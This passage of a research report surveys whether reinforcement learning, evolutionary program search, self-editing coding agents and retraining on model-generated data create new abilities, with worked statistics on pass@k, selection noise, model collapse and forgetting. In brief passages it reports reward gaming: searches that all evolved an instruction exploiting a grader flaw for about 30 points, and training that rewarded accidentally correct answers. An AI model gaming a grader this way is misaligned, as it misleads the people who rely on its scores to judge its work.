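The experiments are good evidence about ordinary RLVR runs, but they could hardly have shown a model learning to solve the hardest problems. About a third of the training problems had no correct answer in 256 attempts. If a problem's success rate is below 1 in 256, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer at most about 3% of the time, so those problems gave almost no training signal. The runs therefore show what happens when nearly all the reward comes from problems the model can already solve.

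Evidence from inside the model supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) checked every 100 updates for attention heads that mattered for competition problems but had not mattered before training. Supervised training on worked solutions added many such heads, and most of them remained important. Under GRPO, only a few were active at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues infer that GRPO mainly reuses pathways the model already has. But their method keeps only the highest-scoring connections, so a head near the cut-off could seem to appear or vanish after a very small change.

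### A few hundred choices per answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced much of the gain from reinforcement learning to particular tokens. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, with GRPO for 460 updates. On 120 AIME problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the original model write the answers while the trained one ran alongside. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving 90% of the full gain.

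The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the original model to do the same by itself recovered 35% of the gain. Copying other visible habits did not work. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at certain kinds of places cut the original model's accuracy to 4.5%. When the original model began with "Alright" but used its own first choice wherever the two models disagreed, its accuracy reached only 14.7%, so much of the benefit came from the trained model's particular choices.

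These results partly support the amplification view, because the original model could write 96% of a much better answer. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% is roughly 250 choices that the original model would not have ranked first, though it might have made any one of them by chance. Nearly three quarters of the changes in a sample of successful answers were ordinary wording, and nobody has worked out how many of the changes mattered.

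With 256 attempts, the mixed answers also solved more of the 120 problems (67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the original). Only the lead over the trained model is statistically clear. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, perhaps because training also made its answers less varied.

### Long solutions from more reliable steps

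Amplifying small skills can make a large one possible when every step of a solution has to be right. If training raises the success rate of each of ten independent steps from 60% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making each step 1.5 times as reliable therefore makes the whole solution 58 times as likely to succeed. With 20 steps, the chance rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 12%, so a sample of 128 answers would almost certainly contain no successes before training and several afterwards.

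This change is more than an effect of strict scoring, because a ten-step proof or program with one wrong step is usually of little use.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea on four invented systems of algebra. In one, each element is three letters, and combining two elements adds the positions of their matching letters in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and wrapping around after Z, so A,C,Z and B,B,C give B,D,B. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models for 100 GRPO updates on single operations only, then tested the models on problems with two to five operations in a row.

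After training, a model solved 22.6% of the problems it had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt in eight succeeded. Its success rate on the newly solved problems averaged about 60%. The success rate on a whole problem correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

The models were never rewarded for solving a multi-step problem, so they must have gained this ability from training on the parts. This is strong evidence for the composition argument, at least for tasks that split cleanly into steps. Some of the gain may simply reflect learning the required answer format, since the marking accepted only exact matches and the models could have learned the format from single operations. Some single-step skills also got worse during training, mainly in the Llama and Gemma models.

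In a 2025 study, Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of invented functions that transform strings of text. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving problems that required two of these functions in a row. The model became able to apply longer chains than any it had practised. Supervised training on the same problems did not have this effect. The order of training mattered, since the model already knew each function before it had to combine them.

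### From no measured success to near-perfect scores

Results from longer training also challenge the amplification view. In the ProRL project (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Some tasks gave partial credit. The method penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy, and the researchers periodically replaced that copy with the current model so that training could continue.

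*ProRL* reported that the model's abilities expanded most on tasks where it had started out weak. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, single out two-dimensional letter puzzles as the tasks where this happened. But they also point out that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

Sun and colleagues therefore built a set of separate programming tasks called DELTA. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and send the robot to different places. The researchers invented a text language for these programs, so no model could have seen solutions in that form.

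In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. It did not improve when trained with a pass/fail reward, as expected when every group of attempts fails.

The researchers then rewarded the fraction of tests that each program passed. This partial credit improved the programs for about 100 updates and then stopped helping, when fewer than 0.01% of attempts were fully correct. Starting from a model trained this way, they switched back to the pass/fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed under 1% for about 450 updates, then jumped, and eventually reached nearly 100%.

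Neither reward was enough alone. Partial credit first made complete solutions attainable, and the strict reward then made them common. At 768 programs per update, the flat stretch included about 346,000 attempts. Its shape fits the p² calculation well, since a success rate that climbs from 0.01% to 1% looks flat on an ordinary graph. The puzzles also differ mainly in which colours they specify, so one general method could solve all of them at once.

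The kind of preparation mattered as much as its difficulty. Some runs replaced partial credit with practice on other puzzle families. Practice on recognizing repeated colour patterns led to near-complete success on HAS, but practice on similarly difficult puzzles that treat colours as binary numbers did not, presumably because those puzzles require a different method. Saving successful programs and showing them to the model again brought the jump sooner, though progress afterwards was slower than with the ordinary method.

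In a harder family of problems called PREPEND, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit. Its partial score rose modestly and then levelled off. Partial credit helps only if it brings the model close enough to a complete solution.

Another DELTA task was to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model could already solve some of the easiest versions, so the researchers used only a pass/fail reward and trained it on six kinds of problem together. Its success rate jumped to about 70% near update 200. The trained model also solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a box that both rotates and moves, compared with almost none before training. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as recognizing that a ball's path repeats exactly.

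The HAS result counts as a new trait under this report's definition, because the trained model passed a stated test that the starting model failed. In the bouncing-ball experiment, reinforcement learning readily combined known methods but did not find a qualitatively different one, which suggests a limit on how new such traits are.

### Do new internal features mean new abilities?

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for new abilities in a model's internal activity. It sorted training problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts, then trained separate copies of the model on the easy, medium and hard ones. A separate network broke the activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to accompany particular kinds of text. Thirty-five features associated with reasoning rose only in training on hard problems, while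 five rose only with easy problems and four only with medium ones.

The study describes a feature as emerging if its score rose strongly during training on one set of problems without a similar rise on the others. A feature that was already weakly active at the start could meet this criterion.

The rise in features also did not improve performance. The model trained on hard problems averaged 30.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.7% for one trained on the full set. Training on some hard problems rewarded answers that were right by accident or had no valid reasoning. The rise in features is therefore weak evidence of new abilities.

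The researchers got a more informative result by reversing the hard problems, giving the model the answer and asking it to recover one of the numbers in the question. Training on these reversed problems raised the average to 36.9%. The reversed problems gave the model more chances to succeed, much as partial credit did for HAS.

### Why pass@k cannot settle the dispute

Pass@k can overstate a model's ability when a wrong method may still give the right answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times would give about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once, and 1,024 guesses would raise this to about 64%. Models do not guess evenly across this range, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

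The comparison may also favour the original model because its answers vary more, which gives wrong reasoning more chances to reach the right number by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per 16 attempts, and the trained model gave 8.0.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 very hard items that the original model solved in a set of school-level problems, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Among the hardest AIME problems, the same was true of five out of six, excluding one ambiguous case. They also found the crossover in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole effect, though it could easily affect differences of a few points on AIME.

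The opposite error is to conclude that a model's success rate is zero because it failed all k attempts. If it fails 128 out of 128, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would fail all 128 attempts in more than a quarter of tests. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a success.

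The evidence that the model initially failed is stronger for HAS because there were many similar puzzles. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. If the puzzles were also equally hard, its success rate was below about 0.023%. At that upper limit, training would still find a success about once every six updates, so the test does not rule out that the model already produced a complete solution very occasionally.

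More attempts would narrow the range but could not prove that an ability was absent, because a language model normally gives at least some probability to every possible token, and therefore to every possible solution. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would eventually include a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts, and argue that a realistic number is the useful test. That test is reasonable for deciding what a model can do in practice, but it cannot show whether training strengthened a very rare solution or assembled one from parts.

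Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both excluded the least likely tokens at each step, sampling only from those that made up the top 95% of the probability. This can make it impossible to sample some solutions to which the model gives a small probability. Average scores also don't show which problems changed. A model that gains three problems and loses six has a lower pass@k, but it can solve three problems it couldn't before.

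### Where the two sides agree, and how long the gains took

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR may add no new knowledge, but they count a long solution as a new ability if the model could not complete it before. Yue and colleagues draw their conclusion about current methods and suggest that better exploration, more training or repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. Sun and colleagues agree that easier tasks and weaker training set-ups mostly improve existing skills.

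Both sides also accept that a pass/fail reward cannot reinforce a solution that never appears among the model's attempts, so trainers need a way to get the first successes. They can start with problems the model sometimes solves, much as breeders depend on variation already present in a population. Otherwise, they have to give partial credit or have the model practice easier related tasks or the separate steps.

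| Task and source | Success before training | Help beyond a pass/fail reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Yue and colleagues) | About 10% of single attempts | None | 150 to reach 25% on new problems |
| Chains of invented operations (Wang and colleagues) | None in 128 attempts on the problems counted | Practice on single operations | 100, enough for 22.6% of those problems |
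| Bouncing-ball programs (Sun and colleagues) | Some of the easiest problems | Six related kinds of problem together | About 200 before the jump |
| HAS puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | None in 128 attempts | Partial credit first | About 450 after the warm-up |
| PREPEND puzzles (Sun and colleagues) | No complete solutions | Partial credit | Never during the run |
| Mixed tasks including puzzles (ProRL) | Very low on some tasks | Partial credit on some tasks | More than 2,000 in the whole run |

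These counts suggest that the wait is longer when initial success is lower, but they come from different tasks and small open models, so they do not establish a general rate. The number of attempts per update also varies, from 768 in Sun and colleagues' basic set-up to 1,024 in Yue and colleagues'.

A failed run is especially hard to interpret. By the p² calculation, a starting success rate ten times lower makes the flat stretch about ten times longer. A task like HAS could need around 4,500 updates instead of 450, and researchers who stopped after 1,000 would see no sign that the ability would appear later.

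## How quickly do populations of programs and agents produce something new?

Population search keeps a lucky attempt, as a program or a set of instructions, and builds on it directly in the next round, whereas reinforcement learning turns it into a small change in a model's probabilities. Researchers have run population searches with random edits for decades. Many now let a language model write the edits, which takes more computation per round but makes each round much more likely to help.

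### The loop

Most of these systems repeat the same cycle:

1. Keep an archive of candidates and their scores. It may start with one crude program.
2. Choose a parent, usually favouring high scores.
3. Change the parent, either at random or by asking a language model for an improved version.
4. Run the new candidate on a test and record its score.
5. Add it to the archive if it meets the retention rule, then return to step 2.

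The strictest retention rule keeps only the best candidate so far. Fitness rises quickly under this rule, but the search cannot cross a fitness valley unless a single edit reaches the other side. Many systems therefore also keep weaker candidates. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two common methods. One divides the population into separate "islands", and the other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind.

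A random edit to a program usually breaks it, while a language model mostly writes code that runs and can use the parent program's score and error messages. A model can also make several changes that only work together. Suppose an improvement needs three changes that are useless separately, and a random edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each one. All three would occur together once in a trillion edits. A model whose training text included the technique might write all three once in a hundred attempts, so the search would not have to go through programs with only one or two of the changes.

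How much the model shortens the search depends on what it already tends to write. If the model would propose a method only once in a million attempts, the search still needs about a million candidates to find it, unless earlier rounds produce programs that make the method a more likely next edit.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. Its developers said it needed thousands of model-written candidates per problem, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, had used millions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it matched the best known result on most and improved on several.

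AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, and the successful program resulted from 15 successive edits. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 4,096 rows, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than the Strassen-based one. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known count for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and beat it for 14.

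Anyone can check the recipe by algebra, and other researchers have developed it further. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that uses 204 other operations, such as additions, and works in any number system that allows division by two. The recipe is new, but the program that found it is an improved version of a familiar kind of numerical search.

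*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a case closer to pure tuning. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows as they get larger. AlphaEvolve rewrote the researchers' existing program for calculating an upper limit on the exponent, to lower that limit. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, so a thousand candidates would take one processor about seven months. The team then confirmed the new limit in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors.

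The number of rounds doesn't include the time people spend preparing the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar overhead in evolving probes, which are small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activity. The search greatly improved its starting program, but the gains on separate test data were smaller than the search scores suggested.

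Some searches change a design's structure. *EvolVE* (2026) evolved a circuit for matrix multiplication and cut its delay from 1,280 to 776 nanoseconds. The original circuit held partial results in place while the inputs moved. The evolved one also held one set of inputs in place, which removed the need for separate buffers. *EvolVE* calls this a novel architecture, although chip designers already used each idea on its own.

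*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often searches find new structure. It recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each on mathematical problems and programming contests, using five language models and four systems other than AlphaEvolve. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants. Edits that changed a program's architecture were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times as high.

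The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their constants, with 24 evaluations each. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program reached 0.886. Later rounds in these runs added little beyond what ordinary tuning could achieve. This is weaker evidence about the early rounds, because the intermediate programs already contained whatever structure those rounds had produced.

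### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same loop to coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, changing and running code. It started with one agent that had only a command line and a file editor. In each round, an agent from the archive studied its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout.

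The search favoured parents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive could be selected. A new agent entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. After 80 rounds, with one new agent per round, the success rate on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

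Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the search. One removed self-modification, so the original agent made every edit. The other removed the archive, so each agent descended from the latest one. The full system beat both. Without an archive, one bad edit handicaps every later agent, and the search cannot return to an older agent that would have been a better starting point.

The evolved agents gained better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. These were new structures by the definition used here, since the first agent lacked them, but human engineers already used similar ones. Anthropic had reported 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified set in 2024 with the same language model and a simple hand-built agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests covered only part of that set, so the scores are not exactly comparable. Still, the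 search seems mostly to have recovered performance the model could already support.

Later systems let more of the process evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed procedure for writing its improvement instructions, and *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that procedure editable too. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves the agents together with the evaluators that score them. Its researchers call the work preliminary and want to test it in longer searches (University of Cambridge, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, 2026).

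### Random changes to a model's parameters

Evolution strategies change a language model's parameters directly, without calculating a gradient. Each round makes n copies of the model, adds a different random change εᵢ to the parameters of each, and gives each copy a score Fᵢ, measured relative to the average. The model then moves toward the changes that scored well:

θ_new = θ + α × average of (Fᵢ εᵢ)

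where α sets the step size. Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that as few as 30 copies per round were enough to train models with billions of parameters. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a model with 500 million parameters improved from about 0.1% to about 14%. The reinforcement learning methods they compared stayed below 1%.

Thirty copies are enough, which is surprising because, for a model of that size, only about 1/4,000 of the length of such a step points up the slope, and the rest is noise. A plausible explanation is that most random directions hardly affect a pretrained model's behaviour, so the noise does little harm. The starting model could already solve a few puzzles, so the process amplified an existing ability. Later in 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues made the copies much more efficient to run and trained a small language model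 from scratch with populations of more than 200,000.

| Search | Size of the search | What was new | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | 15 edits in the successful line | A recipe with 48 multiplications | Other researchers, by algebra |
| AlphaEvolve, matrix exponent | About 5 processor-hours per candidate | A lower limit from a tuned program | The same team, in exact arithmetic |
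| *EvolVE* circuit | An extended search | A combination of known designs | The same team |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds, 80 new agents | Known kinds of tool, new to the agent | The same team; *Darwin Gödel Machine* also passed peer review for the ICLR conference |
| Evolution strategies, Countdown | 30 copies per round | A more reliable existing ability | The same team |

### Replicators without a goal

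All these searches score candidates on a goal that someone chose. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues removed the score. They started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a tiny language whose instructions can copy and overwrite bytes. In each epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair, ran the result and split it again, so programs could rewrite themselves and each other.

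In about 40% of runs, self-replicating programs appeared and took over within 16,000 epochs, or about a billion pairings. If the chance were the same in every epoch, the average wait would be around 31,000 epochs. Once replicators existed, selection needed no outside score, because a program that copies itself becomes more common. Avida, by contrast, starts with a human-written replicator.

Replicators also arose when the researchers turned off random mutation, since the programs kept altering one another. In the later book *What Is Life?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that replicators form largely when fragments that already copy themselves imperfectly merge. Replicators arose in other languages too, including one for a simulated 1970s processor, but not in SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The researchers wrote a SUBLEQ replicator by hand, but it was much longer, which probably makes it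 far harder to reach by chance.

### Why the gains come early

Pelleriti and colleagues describe the typical run as "jackpot-then-flat". The best program was only four edits from the starting program in the median contest run and six in the median mathematical run, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to it. In the median run, about 30% of the lines the search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

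Some flattening would occur even without repetition. A hundred independent draws from the same distribution produce about 5.2 new records on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), and half of those come within the first seven draws. The next hundred draws add only about 0.7 more. An early rise followed by a plateau is therefore poor evidence that a search builds on its earlier discoveries.

The timing of the best program is more informative. If the programs were independent draws, the best would be equally likely to appear at any point, so the median run would find it halfway through. The median contest run found its best program 49% of the way through, almost exactly as expected from independent draws. The median mathematical run found it 75% of the way through, which suggests that later rounds built on earlier programs, though perhaps only by tuning them.

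Written instructions can improve even faster. *Skill-R1* (Vishe, Surana and colleagues, 2026) evolved "skills", which are instructions given to a language model before it attempts a task. A small second model rewrote each skill based on which attempts had succeeded, and reinforcement learning trained it to write better revisions. The model that attempted the tasks stayed fixed.

On GAIA, a set of tasks that require several steps and outside tools, most of the improvement came by the third of five generations. The share of tasks solved at least once was 9.3% in the first generation, 46.3% in the fourth and 50.0% in the fifth. These shares would fit 5, 25 and 27 of 54 tasks, so the final gain may have been only two tasks. The average success rate per attempt in the same generations rose from 6% to 37% and then 44%, so the last generation mainly made solutions more reliable.

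Gains came early because a missing step or a wrong tool call can ruin every attempt, so correcting it helps at once. Once the skill avoids these common failures, each remaining correction affects fewer attempts. Progress was also quick because the second model revised each skill after seeing verified results on the same task. Vishe and colleagues therefore partly measured how well the system retries a task with feedback, which is easier than learning a skill for unfamiliar tasks.

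### When the test cannot tell better from worse

A search can also stall because it discards its improvements. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They generated 100 skills and measured each one's quality over repeated attempts. A selector that saw one attempt per skill picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Language models that read the whole attempt did no better.

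Better skills did exist. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the average success rate was 49.2%, and the estimated rate with the best skill for each task was 61.8%. Most of that 12.6-point difference was due to luck, because the same calculation would give 58.4% if all 100 skills were equally good. The remaining 3.4 points came from real differences between the skills.

A simple example helps explain the coin-toss result. Suppose one skill succeeds in 50% of attempts and another in 55%. After one attempt each, they tie half the time, and a selector that breaks ties at random picks the better skill 52.5% of the time. With 16 attempts each, it is right about 61% of the time. It needs about 540 attempts each to be right 95% of the time.

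Breeders face the same problem when heritability is low, because the largest animals then owe their size mostly to conditions such as food. In a search, the measured score corresponds to the animal's size and the candidate's true quality to its inherited part. The equivalent of heritability is

h² = V_true / (V_true + V_noise / m)

where V_true is the variance in true quality among candidates, V_noise is the variance from luck in one evaluation, and m is the number of evaluations per candidate. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, then gives the real improvement from choosing the candidate with the highest score.

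Suppose the candidates' true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the noise in one evaluation has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the highest figure Zeng and colleagues measured on Terminal-Bench.

| Candidates | Evaluations of each | h² | Winner's apparent lead | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 11.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.05 | 15.5 points | 0.7 points |
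| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 17.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 16 | 0.44 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |

A population a hundred times larger adds only 0.3 points, because it mostly supplies candidates with luckier scores. With 1,600 evaluations, testing 100 candidates sixteen times each gives more than twice the improvement of testing 1,600 candidates once each.

Noise does further damage when the search keeps the winner's lucky score as the score to beat. In the first row, a new candidate that is truly 3 points better than the winner has less than a 4% chance of beating the recorded score. Zeng and colleagues saw searches stall within four rounds when an ordinary skill drew an unusually high score. They also re-evaluated every version from 32 runs of two methods. The scores recorded during the search had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the re-evaluated scores changed by between -3.2 and +0.4 points.

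Averaging 16 evaluations at each selection step raised the mean final test score over 16 runs from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. This is direct evidence that noise had limited the search, though it comes from one method on one benchmark, and the averaging requires 16 times as much evaluation.

Noisy selection can find an improvement if it is large enough. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the original grader treated formulas as empty cells, so an instruction to write plain values raised scores by about 30 points. All eight runs of one method with one model produced this instruction. After the researchers repaired the grader, the same instruction raised scores by only about 6 points, and 2 of 12 new runs kept the behaviour.

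Zeng and colleagues did not test searches for programs with exact, repeatable scores, such as AlphaEvolve's. In these searches, h² is 1 for whatever the test measures, so selection can accumulate very small improvements. An exact score can still mislead if the test covers too few cases. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two systems both improved their public scores on one contest problem, but on the hidden tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

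## What builds up in learned systems and slows further gains?

A population search sometimes keeps a bad edit because it happened to score well, and every later program in that line inherits it. Such edits are one of several possible counterparts in machine learning to the mutation load in living populations. Damage resembles a mutation load only if later rounds inherit it, it makes further learning harder, and nobody can easily remove it, for example by going back to a checkpoint.

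### Models trained on their predecessors' output

Language models increasingly train on text that earlier models wrote. Doing this repeatedly can make models worse, which is called model collapse. A round here is one complete training run, not one SGD step.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the idea widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, by training it further on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then generated a continuation for every 64-token passage, and they trained the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

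Training on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. When later rounds used no original data, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5 to 50% above the first model's level. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. The models in this second setup also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the two results are not perfectly comparable.

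Rare material disappears first, through random drift like that in biological populations, with examples in place of individuals. Suppose one example in a dataset of 1,000 contains a certain fact, and each round draws 1,000 new examples at the frequencies of the previous set. The fact has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of being lost in the first round, and once lost it cannot return. After 100 rounds, only about 2% of such facts remain.

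Complete collapse to a single outcome takes far longer. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of examples, D, times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. This estimate seems too high when there are very many possible outcomes, because in population genetics all members of a population of size D descend from a single ancestor after about 2D generations on average, however varied the founders were. But when D is in the trillions, even 2D rounds is far more than anyone will run. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some rare material.

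In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether keeping the old data prevents the decline. They trained each model from scratch, starting with 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. The losses below are for a model with nine million parameters.

| Training data after round 1 | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 4 | Loss in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
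| The latest model's output only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not given |
| The original stories and all later output | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not given |

The larger training set probably explains part of the improvement in the last row. But the training sets in the middle row were equally large and the results still got worse, so size alone was not enough.

In a simple linear model, keeping old data stops the error from growing without limit. If each round's data replace the last, the squared error after n rounds is n times the first round's. If the data accumulate, round i supplies 1/i of the total so far, so its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … keeps the squared error below π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's. But in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models, glasses and accessories became rarer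 in the generated faces even when data accumulated.

Filtering the generated data can also prevent collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) found that imperfect verifiers, which reject bad examples, were enough to prevent it in a matrix calculation and in news summaries. Over many rounds, though, the filter's errors matter more. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows for linear regression that repeated filtering pulls the model toward whatever the verifier favours, so early gains level off and may reverse. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on a fixed amount of reward-filtered data per round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round mostly avoided this decline. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that a filter based on too narrow a sample can itself remove diversity.

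Some researchers remain more pessimistic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites findings that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models are more vulnerable. Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, ranging from any loss compared with training on real data to error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) presents a theory in which a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a source that keeps drifting, but can safely learn from synthetic data from a stable source.

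Collapse therefore passes the first two tests, since each model inherits errors through its data and learns less well as a result. It usually fails the third, because a saved copy of the original text prevents most of the harm. The risk is greater where real examples are scarce or nobody kept them.

### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Developers usually train a language model in several further stages after the first long one, and each can weaken abilities learned earlier. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites work in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined during successive fine-tuning. Larger models lost more, within a range of one to seven billion parameters.

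The training method strongly affects how much a model's other abilities decline when it learns a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers from another source. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

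Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far each method moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the tuned model's probability. Suppose the original model words a correct answer in two ways, each half the time. A reward that accepts both wordings favours neither, so the divergence can stay at 0. Supervised examples that always use the first wording might raise its probability to 99%, for a divergence of about 1.6. The model trained on those examples is no more accurate than the one trained with the reward, but its behaviour has changed much more.

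In a small network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the parameters had changed explained 34 to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from learning on the model's own answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and finds that generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data can be enough to get this advantage.

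Each of Shenfeld and colleagues' models learned only one new task, so their results don't show what happens over many rounds. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot models on a sequence of tasks with reinforcement learning and found little forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of recent image-and-text tasks and found that standard reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting. They note that the usual penalty for moving away from the old model covers only the current task's data, while the forgetting occurs on earlier tasks. The greater variety of tasks could plausibly explain the different results, but the models and tasks also differed in other ways.

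Forgetting is inherited because the next round starts from the changed parameters, but it is less clear whether forgetting slows later gains. Losing one ability need not make another harder to learn, unless the new ability depends on the old one. For example, the hypermutating Michigan bacteria lost growth on many foods but kept improving on glucose.

Trainers can reduce forgetting by mixing in old examples or using methods that change the model less, but this may slow new learning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a three-billion-parameter model's internal mechanisms than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

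### Networks that become harder to train

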